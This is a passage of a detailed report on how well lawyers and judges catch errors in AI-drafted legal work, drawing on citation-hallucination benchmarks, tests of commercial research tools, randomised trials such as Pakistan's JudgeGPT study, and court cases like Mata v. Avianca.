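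A gauge is either in the red zone or not, whereas lawyers can reasonably disagree about what a judgment stands for. This should make a reviewer more likely to accept a doubtful claim, because nothing she reads will flatly contradict it. It also means that fewer of the claims she accepts are clearly errors. Both effects are inferences and apply mainly to contested points. Many legal claims evidently have an answer that two careful readers will share. When a second expert reviewed 40 of the misstated holdings in Liu's dataset, the experts agreed on 95% of them and considered the rest borderline.

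### Legal errors, from the easiest to the hardest to find

A legal draft can contain several kinds of error, and a reviewer who catches nearly all of one kind may miss most of another. The table orders these kinds of error roughly by the work needed to find them.

| Error | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Invented case | Looking up the citation |
| False quotation | Comparing the words with the original |
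| Real case that does not support the claim | Reading and interpreting the case |
| Outdated law | Searching for later judgments and amendments |
| Missing authority | Repeating the research |
| Weak reasoning | Working through the argument independently |

Invented cases attract the most publicity, but *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes them as only the simplest kind of failure. They still occur. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented or carried the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Current models may do better.

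The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. Other courts had typically cited the cases in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for those in GPT-4o's. Lawyers are less likely to recognise obscure cases, so they have to look up more of the citations.

False quotations are easy to find by comparing them word for word with the source. Liu's team planted misquotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, and GPT-5 caught 95.2% of them. A tired human reader might do much worse, because the altered sentence still means the same thing.

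It is harder to notice that a real case has been cited for something it doesn't support, because looking up the citation turns up a genuine judgment. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 court matters in a public database of AI hallucinations involved this error. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders described misleading summaries as harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One had asked the AI tools in Westlaw and LexisNexis whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer might describe a split between the courts and cite a case that didn't support that description.

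Even reading the cited source may not reveal that the law is outdated. India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that an amendment on enforcing contracts did not apply to earlier agreements, then recalled that judgment in 2024. A memo that presents the 2022 ruling as settled law would pass a check against the judgment. The lawyer has to look for what happened afterwards, but the main free US database that Liu's team used does not show whether a precedent is still good law.

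*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three AI systems on ten questions about this amendment and related recent law. ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) answered seven correctly, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. On basic questions about forming a contract, they scored 80% to 100%. Meta AI rated its confidence at nine or ten out of ten for 19 of its 60 answers that were wrong. The prompt told each system to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have inflated its confidence. Even so, a reviewer shouldn't treat a confident tone as evidence that the law is current.

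Missing authority and weak reasoning are at the bottom of the table because the reviewer has no particular sentence to look up. A memo whose citations are all accurate might correctly state that a deadline runs from the date of notice, then assume without argument that an unopened email counts as notice. Liu's five error categories include neither kind of error, so detection rates from that benchmark cover only the part of legal review that is easier to check.

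### How accurate the research tools are

The best-known test of commercial products is now mainly of historical interest. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) put more than 200 legal questions to tools sold in 2024, some of which vendors had marketed as free of hallucinations. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. The legal products hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. In one example, Lexis+ AI presented the US constitutional test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022.

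Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested newer tools that survey the law of all 50 US states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct overpaid food benefits from a person's unemployment payments. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. The two products made very different mistakes:

| Tool | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers that were right | Share of relevant state laws found |
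|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA (academic tool) | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Reviewers would catch Westlaw's errors more easily than Lexis+ AI's. On the question about food benefits, Westlaw wrongly answered yes for Alaska and cited unrelated sections of the law, which a lawyer could open and reject. Lexis+ AI left Alabama off its list, although Alabama has such a law, so a lawyer would have no Alabama citation to check. Lexis+ AI had the higher accuracy score, but more errors would probably survive review with it than with Westlaw.

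These scores may understate the commercial products' accuracy. Afane and colleagues took the correct answers from a compilation by government attorneys, then discovered that the attorneys had missed some laws. After they corrected for this, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%, but they did not make the same corrections for the other two tools. Some of the researchers had also helped develop STARA. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per query, so they shortened each question's background.

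The attorneys' omissions show that unaided legal research is not a perfect standard either. In October 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI compared lawyers with three legal products and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions. The AI tools equalled or exceeded the lawyers' accuracy, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the results did not include the market leaders. At least one major vendor took part but then declined to have its results published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors withhold poor results, the published ones will look better than the market as a whole.

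Demir's October 2026 test is more recent but covers general models, not legal products. Models had to pick from a list the holding for which a court had cited a case. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the six generative models, was right 88.2% of the time when the list always included the correct answer. When the list sometimes omitted it, every model's accuracy fell, by 10 to 19 percentage points. Legal researchers often look for a case that may not exist, so the lower scores are probably the better guide.

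### When a better tool leaves more errors

Better tools make fewer errors, but they may also make reviewers less watchful. A simple calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose a memo contains 20 claims, each claim is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer catches a share d of the wrong ones. The chance that a particular claim is wrong and the reviewer misses it is p(1 − d). If errors occur independently, the chance that at least one survives in the memo is:

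1 − (1 − p(1 − d))²⁰

The rates in this table are assumptions, not measurements.

| Claims that are wrong (p) | Errors the reviewer catches (d) | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 18% |
| 1% | 80% | 4% |
| 1% | 40% | 11% |
| 1% | 0% | 18% |
| 2% | 40% | 21% |

With the original tool, 5% of claims are wrong and a careful reviewer catches 80% of those errors, so about 18% of memos go out with an error. If a better tool cuts the error rate to 1% and the reviewer becomes less careful and catches only 40%, the share of memos with an error falls to 11%, so clients get more reliable memos despite the weaker review.

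The better tool loses its advantage when p(1 − d) is as high as it was before. If the tool makes one-fifth as many errors, the reviewer can miss up to five times as large a share of them before the memos get worse. She was missing 20%, so she could stop checking entirely and the memos would be no worse than before. With a smaller improvement, to a 2% error rate, she must still catch at least half of the errors to keep the memos from getting worse. If she catches only 40%, the error rate has to fall below about 1.7% for the memos to improve.

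Even with a lower error rate, memos can become less reliable if a very careful reviewer starts missing a larger share of the errors. A reviewer who caught 95% of errors at the 5% rate would have to catch at least 75% at the 1% rate to keep the memos as reliable as before.

How far vigilance would fall in legal work is unknown. Williams notes that existing studies of legal AI do not measure how detectable its errors are. The medical students' logs give a rough idea of the size of the effect. The students spent 34% of their time reading the drug reference when they had no alerts, and 18% when they had correct ones. A large drop in checking is therefore plausible, though reading about half as much does not necessarily mean catching half as many errors.

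The formula also assumes that a better tool's errors are as easy to find as the old tool's. If developers mainly eliminate invented cases, the remaining errors will be subtler, and d will fall even if the reviewer works just as hard. Longer drafts can also cancel the benefit. With an error rate of 1% and a detection rate of 40%, the risk returns to 18% once the memo has about 34 claims. Memos could well get that long, since newer models tend to cite more cases per document.

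Treating errors as independent is a reasonable approximation, judging by the better of the two GPT-5 systems that Das and colleagues tested. If its errors were independent, about 24% of its answers would contain at least one, given its error rate and the length of its answers. The actual figure was 20%. Errors may cluster slightly, perhaps because one misunderstanding affects several claims. A bigger problem is that the calculation leaves out missing authorities, because it counts only the claims that appear in the memo.

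### The verification-value paradox

A lawyer who avoids these risks by checking everything may lose the time that the tool saved. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that this will often happen. The net value of an AI tool is its efficiency gain minus the cost of verifying its output, and Yuvaraj expects the need for verification to grow with the gain, often leaving a negligible net value. Yuvaraj's reasons are that AI models cannot determine whether a statement is true, their workings are opaque, and lawyers have strict duties of honesty to the court. In a passage quoted by the legal news site Above the Law, Yuvaraj concludes that people have "grossly overestimated" the value of AI to legal practice because they underestimate the cost of checking.

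Suppose a lawyer needs six hours to research and write a memo unaided, but can draft it in half an hour with a tool. If the draft has 20 claims and each takes 12 minutes to check, the review takes four hours and she saves an hour and a half. If each claim takes 16.5 minutes, she saves no time.

She could save more time by checking selectively. The rule of thumb in the first section left out the chance, d, that a check reveals the error. With it, checking a claim that is wrong with probability p is worthwhile if the check costs less than p × d × H, where H is the harm if the error remains. Suppose a 12-minute check costs €50 of the lawyer's time and reveals 80% of errors. It is worthwhile if the harm would exceed €1,250 at an error rate of 5%, or €6,250 at 1%. A false citation in a filed brief could easily cost more than that, but a minor point in an exploratory memo usually would not.

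H is hard to estimate. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check, and so tries ratios of one, five and ten. The harm to the lawyer may also differ from the harm to the client. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-written briefs because sanctions and malpractice claims make skipping the check more expensive. But lawyers continue to be sanctioned for their filings, which suggests that this risk doesn't persuade all of them to check. Sanctions also give lawyers more reason to look for invented cases, which an opponent can easily expose, than for a missing authority that nobody else may notice.

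Yuvaraj offers the paradox as a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). A practitioner's critique, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that no new empirical evidence supports it and that lawyers adopt AI only for particular parts of a file. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, where verification takes little effort, from core legal work, where it takes a lot.

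The objection about tasks seems right, because a tool can save a lot of time on a task without its answer taking long to check. A legal provision, for example, may be slow to find, but reading it shows whether it is the right one. One public defender asked ChatGPT to locate a provision in Washington State's code and still found the right one relatively quickly, even though ChatGPT's first answer was wrong.

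Compiling the state survey tables on unemployment insurance takes teams of government attorneys more than six months, so a tool that did it in minutes would save months of work. But the answers still have to be checked, and while an attorney can check a "yes" by reading the cited statute, checking a "no" means searching the state's code. With a tool like Lexis+ AI, which missed 71% of the relevant laws, an attorney who needed a complete survey would have to redo most of it.

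The argument also depends on how much checking lawyers have to do. Yuvaraj holds that they must exhaustively verify anything an AI model produces. Williams explains that the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion is less strict. Under it, the amount of verification depends on the tool and the task, and lawyers can do less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. That would let lawyers keep more of the time they save as tools improve, but only where they know the tools' error rates for the task.

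Human work needs checking as well. Liu's AI checkers found more than ten typographical errors in appellate briefs written before language models were common, and checking an AI draft is not entirely new work for a partner who would have reviewed a junior colleague's memo anyway. The paradox is most convincing for contested questions in a document that a lawyer will file, where an error can have serious consequences and finding a missing authority means repeating the research.

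## Experiments with law students, lawyers and judges using generative AI

Randomised trials in Pakistan and the United States suggest that generative AI, which writes text, helps law students and judges get more done, usually without making their work worse. None of these trials measured the detection rate, which Williams considers the most critical figure for human review. A search found no experiments that planted errors in AI-written legal drafts and tested lawyers or judges on them.

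### Pakistan's trial of JudgeGPT

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest trial, which took place in working courts. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 courts to three groups. The judges were volunteers and made up about half of Pakistan's trial judiciary.

Two of the groups received JudgeGPT, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, a keyword search selects the ten most relevant passages from a collection of 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes. The model, which has hidden instructions to cite only cases from the collection, then writes an answer with footnotes. Judges can easily check a citation, but they have to open the footnote to read the passage.

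| Judges | JudgeGPT access | Course | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work | 56 | 212 |
| 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | 10 | 25 |
| 182 | No | Technology and law in general | Comparison group | Comparison group |

The JudgeGPT course had six 90-minute lectures with practical assignments and taught judges to check answers against the sources. The other judges also heard about the limits and biases of AI, and Pakistan's Supreme Court had cautioned judges to verify any references JudgeGPT gave them. All of these judges therefore had good reason to be careful.

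The comparison group had no JudgeGPT accounts but could use other chatbots. In a follow-up survey, 55% of this group said they used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever the judges were already using, not with work done entirely without AI.

Use of JudgeGPT eventually fell, from 692 active accounts out of 1,326 in March 2025 to 234 out of 1,531 in May 2026. Some judges may have moved to newer chatbots, since GPT-4 predates the models that reason at length before answering, as The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* points out.

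In the chat logs, an average of about 40% of a judge's conversations involved general questions about the law, 17% improving existing text and 15% writing something new. In about a fifth of prompts, judges handed over a substantial part of the decision to the tool, for example by describing a smuggling case and asking whether the accused was entitled to bail. An undetected error in one of those answers could directly affect someone's liberty.

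### More cases in the same hours

Court records were available only by district and only up to the end of 2024, so the analysis of completed cases covers the first 487 judges who took the JudgeGPT course. In a district where these judges made up 20% of the bench, the courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than they would have with none, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Judges with JudgeGPT did not report spending significantly more or less time on legal research or administration.

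The increase seems large for the amount of use. Scaled up to a district where every judge took the course, it implies about 32% more resolved cases. But these judges sent roughly 22 prompts a month over the first 40 weeks, while judges in the trial reported deciding an average of about 120 cases a month. Most cases probably involved no prompt, so the tool would have had to save a lot of time on a few cases or change how judges handled the rest.

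There are also reasons to doubt the estimate itself. Mehmood and colleagues randomised judges, not districts, and the number of cases resolved nationally rose by 50% between 2023 and 2024. Their analysis adjusts for changes common to all districts, but not for a rise that was larger where more judges had taken the course. The paper's summary statistics also give a maximum of 48 for a district's share of trained judges, which can't exceed 1. This may be a labelling mistake. If the same variable went into the main analysis, a few unusual districts could have inflated the result. However, the result stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time.

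If the estimate is right, trained judges resolved about a third more cases in the same research hours, so they spent about a quarter less research time on each case. They may have found the law faster or checked less, and the figures don't show which.

Mehmood and colleagues also estimate that the courts saved $38.50 for every dollar they spent on JudgeGPT. The estimate compares the cost of running the tool with the salaries of the additional judges the courts would otherwise need. It does not include the cost of errors that end up in judgments.

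### Did the Pakistani judges catch the errors?

The trial found no clear decrease in the quality of decisions. Its first measure was appeals to another judge within the trial courts. In districts with more trained judges, the number of appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, which could be due to chance.

Appeals are a poor test of whether judges caught JudgeGPT's errors, because the average district had only about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. A litigant who would have lost anyway also has little reason to appeal over a false citation.

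A rough calculation shows how easily this measure could fail to detect errors. Suppose that one in 100 judgments by trained judges contained an AI error, and that 5% of those errors led to an appeal that would not otherwise have happened. In a district where 20% of judges were trained, this would add 0.1 appeals per 1,000 cases. The standard error of the trial's estimate is also about 0.1 at that level of training, so the researchers would probably not have detected the increase. Reversals on appeal would be more informative, but there may not be enough to study for several years.

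The second measure was the quality of written judgments. Judges submitted about 4,000 judgments through the courses, and may have chosen their better ones. Mehmood and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5-mini, compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the course. It rated the later judgment better in about 59% of comparisons for judges trained on JudgeGPT, and 42% for the comparison group. The analysis covered only 259 judges, and the difference was borderline statistically significant.

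Two Pakistani lawyers each assessed 90 pairs of the same kind. They agreed with the model 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, so its preferences were about as reliable as a second lawyer's. But the criteria were qualities such as clarity, the presentation of facts and legal reasoning. A reader can assess all of these without looking up any citations, and a well-described but invented precedent could even make a judgment look better.

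The trial also used a commercial detection tool, which classified 15% of the text in the comparison group's judgments as written by AI or with its help. The estimate for judges trained on JudgeGPT was 8.5 percentage points higher, but it is based on only 191 judges, and a more cautious statistical test could not rule out that JudgeGPT had no effect. Even a reliable estimate would not show whether judges had checked the text, because the tool would give the same result for a judge who verified every sentence of a generated paragraph and one who pasted it in unread. It might also give that result for a judge who used a chatbot to polish her own reasoning.

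Some of the apparent stability may reflect imprecise estimates. Judgments by trained judges contained an estimated three fewer references to statutes and precedents than the comparison group's average of about seven. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data cannot rule out a large drop.

The finding of "no decrease in quality" therefore does not show that the judges caught JudgeGPT's errors. They may have caught most of them, but the tool may instead have made so few important errors that quality would have held up without any checking. Errors may also have survived that neither litigants nor GPT-5-mini detected.

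Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how often JudgeGPT was wrong. Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) notes that the researchers do not report hallucination rates. They classified the chats using only the judges' prompts, so this analysis could not reveal errors in the chatbot's answers. They do have chat histories and many of the judges' written decisions. They could identify false statements in JudgeGPT's answers and search for them in the same judge's later judgments to estimate how many ended up there.

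### When students revise strong work with AI

A trial at the University of Minnesota used invented assignments, which made it possible to grade each stage of the work. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz published it in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. About 100 upper-level law students worked on an unfamiliar topic, restrictions that bind the later owners of movable property. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes four tasks:

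1. Students had up to 75 minutes to write a memo explaining the law from five sources. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other worked without AI.
2. Both groups answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. Both groups had up to 60 minutes to apply the law to a client's problem. They could consult their first memo but not AI.
4. Both groups had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

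Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that the students with Gemini finished the first task faster and did 50% to 70% better. Using AI did not reduce their understanding of the law in the second task, although the researchers had predicted it would. The students who had used Gemini also did better in the third task, when nobody had AI.

The researchers suggest that AI gave these students a stronger foundation for their own analysis. But the students also had their AI-assisted memos beside them, so part of the result may simply reflect better notes. If Gemini had misstated an exception to the rule in the first memo, the error could have carried over into the second in the same way.

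In the final task, students with weaker memos often improved them, but some of those with stronger memos made them worse. Midwest Frontier AI quotes the study as finding "a modest deterioration" in many cases. The students' ranking stayed much the same, but their scores moved closer together.

This is the closest any of these trials comes to showing a failure of review. A student with a strong memo had her own good version in front of her and still accepted changes that lowered its quality. Accepting a change was a commission error if it replaced a correct statement with a false one. But the score may instead have fallen because the revision cut a useful argument or made a precise sentence vaguer.

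Regression to the mean may also explain part of the pattern. Grades depend partly on luck, such as how strict the grader is, so students with unusually high or low scores on one version tend to score closer to the average on the next, even if AI has no effect. A group that revised its memos without AI would have shown how much of the change came from this, but both groups used Gemini at that stage.

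The 20-minute deadline probably made the problem worse, because a student could read Gemini's suggestions in that time but could hardly redo the analysis. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI under artificially tight deadlines or when mentally tired. Lawyers may find this advice hard to follow, since a quick draft is most attractive under those conditions.

### Hallucinations left in finished work

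In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) checked students' work for hallucinations. Upper-level law students completed six legal tasks, including drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. They used Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources before writing; OpenAI's o1-preview, an early general model that reasoned before answering; or no AI.

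Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. Productivity usually combines quality and time, so these percentages do not show how much time students saved. A 50% gain could mean that a student wrote an equally good memo in two-thirds of the time, or one that scored 50% higher in the same time.

An earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that o1-preview deepened students' analysis but introduced some hallucinations. Work by students using Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work by students without AI. The published version also concludes that Vincent AI did not increase hallucinations.

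This is better evidence about errors than the Pakistani trial provides because it includes a comparison with unaided work, but it does not give a detection rate. If two hallucinations remain in a student's work, the tool may have produced two and the student caught neither, or it may have produced ten and the student caught eight. The better result for Vincent AI could therefore come from a more accurate tool, citations that were easier to check, or both.

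The comparison between the tools may also be out of date, because both versions are from 2024. A current model would probably produce fewer hallucinations, but this would not necessarily mean that its users were checking its output better.

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) tested AI summaries of legal complaints and AI highlighting within the complaints in an experiment with 206 law students. Highlighting is easier to check because the surrounding text is already in view, while a reader who doubts a summary has to find the relevant passage first. Both would probably lead to omission errors, since neither points to what it left out. The experiment measured how efficiently students worked, not whether they noticed the AI's mistakes.

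### Why work can improve while errors survive

The table separates the results for quality and time from the evidence on errors. Bednar's team ran the Minnesota trial.

| Trial and task | Quality of the finished work | Time | Evidence on missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehmood and colleagues, judges' ordinary cases | No clear change in appeals, possibly better writing | More cases with no reported change in hours | None |
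| Bednar's team, first memo | 50% to 70% better | Faster | None |
| Bednar's team, revision with AI | Weak memos often better, some strong ones worse | Same 20-minute limit for all | Some students accepted harmful changes |
| Schwarcz and colleagues, six legal tasks | Better with both tools | Higher productivity in five tasks | Hallucinations that remained, but not those students caught |

A quality score can rise even if the user catches none of the AI's errors. Suppose a grader would give a student's unaided memo 60 points out of 100. With AI, the memo is better structured and covers more of the issues, which raises the score to 75, but the AI also adds two false statements about cases. The grader deducts four points for each one left in. A student who catches both errors gets 75, and one who catches neither gets 67, which is still seven points more than she would have scored without AI.

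If the grader does not look up the cases, both students get 75, so the score does not measure detection. The Pakistani quality measure has this weakness.

The same thing happened in Skitka's flight simulator, where the aid improved students' overall performance but caused them to miss events it did not announce. Deducting a few points for an error makes more sense in a simulator than in court. A client could lose her case over a false statement that loses a student four points, even if the rest of the brief is well organised.

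Completion times can be misleading in a similar way. A student who finishes an hour early may have drafted efficiently or skipped an hour of checking, and only a record of what she read would show which.

The improvements still matter. Faster decisions are valuable to a court with a large backlog, and unaided judges make mistakes too. If AI prevents more serious errors than it introduces, litigants could be better off even with poor review. Average quality is the right measure for deciding whether to adopt a tool, provided it includes legal accuracy, but it does not show whether the person who signs the document will catch the tool's errors.

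### The experiment that is missing

A more direct test would look like the trial in which physicians in Pakistan received a language model's advice containing deliberate errors. A brief search found no equivalent trial with practising lawyers or judges, in Europe or elsewhere, but it may have missed recent or unpublished work.

The closest legal work is Liu and colleagues' test of AI citation checkers, which used excerpts from briefs. Researchers could measure a human detection rate by giving lawyers the same excerpts.

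Such a test would also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects every citation will catch every error. GPT-5 caught most of the errors in Liu's excerpts, but only about 40% of its warnings were correct, judging by its score of 55% on a measure that also penalises false alarms. A lawyer with the same record would spend most of her follow-up time on citations that contained no errors.

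Researchers can also plant omissions by deleting a controlling case from an otherwise sound memo and checking whether reviewers name it. Reviewers would probably catch very few of these omissions unless they repeated the research, and an experiment could measure how often they repeat it.

Williams points out that statistical methods for checking documents do not carry over to generated drafts. When lawyers use software to find relevant documents for a lawsuit, they can sample from a fixed collection to estimate how many relevant documents the software missed. A generated memo is a single piece of writing, and the accuracy of one memo is little evidence that the next one is accurate. This is a good objection to certifying a particular draft based on past results. It applies less to a seeded experiment, which measures how reviewers perform across many drafts in which the researchers know where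 the errors are.

Cost may help explain why nobody seems to have done this. Reviewers who find several errors in one memo will start looking for more, so a realistic test should plant only one or two. Researchers would need roughly 100 planted errors to estimate a detection rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points. With one error per memo and four hours per full review, a single group would require about 400 hours of lawyers' time. That would be expensive, but the study would still be much smaller than the Pakistani trial.

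Law students or members of the public would be cheaper to recruit than lawyers, but their results may not apply to lawyers. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 288 lay people. Participants could tell AI-written legal advice from a lawyer's better than chance, but still favoured the AI's advice. A lawyer reviewing an AI draft already knows its source and has to recognise its errors, which is a different task.

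### Does an AI draft anchor a judge's conclusion?

A draft might also influence a judge without containing any identifiable error. Anchoring is the tendency of a starting figure to pull later estimates towards it. Rachlinski and Wistrich, a law professor and a US magistrate judge, illustrate this by asking whether the average law review article published in 2012 had more or fewer than 11,432,839 words. The number is absurd but still likely to affect people's guesses.

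Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* describes a study in which anchoring and other biases influenced the decisions of 167 US magistrate judges, and a later study in which irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. It adds that judges can sometimes compensate for a bias if they know about it and want to correct it.

Martin (2026), in *When AI quietly hijacks legal judgment*, argues that an AI draft is an especially seductive anchor because it looks like something a lawyer would write. This is plausible, and it resembles how some of Layton's pilots moved towards a poor route after the computer proposed it. However, Martin's article is commentary, and the experiments with judges used numbers as anchors. Unlike a number, a draft judgment gives reasons, which might persuade the judge more strongly but also give her something to argue with.

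The search found no experiment that tested the effect of an AI draft on a judge's conclusion. Researchers could give judges the same case file and randomly assign them a draft for the claimant, a draft for the defendant, or no draft. If 70% of judges found for the claimant after reading the first draft and 45% after reading the second, the 25-point gap would measure the drafts' influence. Another group could receive the same drafts from a human clerk, since those may influence judges just as much.

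An important advantage of this design over planting a "wrong" outcome is that researchers do not need to know the correct answer, because two groups of judges with the same file should reach similar results whatever it is.

Judging by the Pakistani logs, the question seems to matter in practice. Some judges asked JudgeGPT to assess a case or write the reasoning with little guidance, so they may have seen its conclusion before settling on their own. Others had already decided and asked only for help with the wording, which leaves less room for anchoring. The trial did not compare the outcomes of these two kinds of request.

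### What the gap means for Europe

Without such experiments, nobody can say what share of errors a European lawyer or judge catches when reviewing an AI draft. The share could be high. European judges may have more time for each case than Pakistani judges, since the EU has about 22 judges per 100,000 inhabitants and Pakistan has fewer than two. Mehmood and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to wealthier court systems. But more time does not guarantee careful checking, and the physicians in the planted-error trial missed errors even though they had other sources available.

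The research on risk scores that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed does not fill the gap either, because a judge who uses a risk score still writes her own reasons, whereas an AI drafting assistant writes them for her.

It is also unclear whether professional experience reduces automation bias. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking AI output more often. They call for similar research with practising advocates and judges to answer this question. Lawyers who have seen a colleague sanctioned might also become more careful, but the survey relied on students' own accounts of their checking and did not measure how many errors they found.

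Differences between legal systems could also affect the results. The American research focuses on invented or misused precedents, which matter most in common-law countries. In much of continental Europe, judges work mainly from codes and statutes, so an outdated version of an article may be a more typical error than a non-existent case. A judge could quickly catch this error by looking up the article in a database that shows the current text, but would also have to know which version applied when the dispute arose. A detection rate for false case citations in American briefs would be weak evidence of how often judges identify the correct version.

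## Court records, surveys and interviews on review in practice

Courts around the world have issued more than 2,300 decisions about AI-invented material, but they are weak evidence of how well lawyers and judges review AI drafts. In most of the best-documented cases, nobody had opened the cited sources before the document went out, so these cases show that professionals sometimes skip review, but not how many errors they catch when they do review.

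### What the main database counts

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began collecting these decisions in April 2025 because he could find little data on how often hallucinations reached courts. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin had collected 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026.

Each entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a decision by a court or tribunal. He includes a decision if it discusses AI use more than in passing and the court finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. He makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed, and calls this a judgment call. Many entries record only a warning.

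Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries on 12 October 2026:

| Who relied on the material | US entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, such as experts, judges and prosecutors | about 20 | 1% |

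The first row has little relevance to professional review, because people without a lawyer may not know that AI tools invent cases or where to look a case up.

The US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026 when Vaquill counted. More searching may explain part of the rise, since Charlotin had to find the earlier cases after the fact. In the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

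The number of cases worldwide seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers have fewer invented cases to catch, and the decline doesn't show that they have become better at catching them.

Some of the decline may also disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but it included only 117 decisions from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions date from earlier quarters. The recent figures will probably keep rising.

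### Mata v. Avianca

The problem became famous through a lawsuit against the airline Avianca by Roberto Mata, who said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, normally practised in New York's state courts, and his firm's research service had limited access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT, which he took to be a "super search engine", for decisions that supported his argument. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the resulting document in March 2023.

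In his sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel describes what each lawyer checked. LoDuca read the text for flow and major grammatical errors but did not open any of the cases. He relied on Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years. LoDuca's review was cursory, but it is not a clear example of automation bias, because he trusted a colleague rather than a machine.

Schwartz checked slightly more. He confirmed two of the cases in his firm's research service, then looked for a decision called *Varghese*, could not find it and relied on it anyway. Castel could not tell whether this search came before the first filing or before a second one in April, which followed a court order to produce the cases. Schwartz testified that he had thought the missing case might be unpublished or hard to access. If that is true, he explained away evidence against the AI's answer, as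 some participants did in the process-control experiments.

He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case existed and was available in the major legal databases. Its answer could not verify the case, because ChatGPT was the source of the error.

The invented opinion also contained warning signs. It began as a claim over a man's death but became a passenger's claim over being denied boarding by an airline. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". A close reader could have become suspicious without checking a database, yet LoDuca signed the April filing that had the opinion attached.

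Schwartz's account of his own thinking may not be reliable. He first told the court that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, then conceded at the hearing that ChatGPT was his research. Castel also rejected his claim that, even after the court had asked for the cases, he could not imagine ChatGPT had invented them. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

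### Ayinde and a case from Florence

The English case concerned a homeless man who wanted his local council to house him while it reviewed its decision on his application. A barrister still in training wrote his legal grounds, citing five cases that do not exist and stating that the council had to provide accommodation, although the statute uses the word "may".

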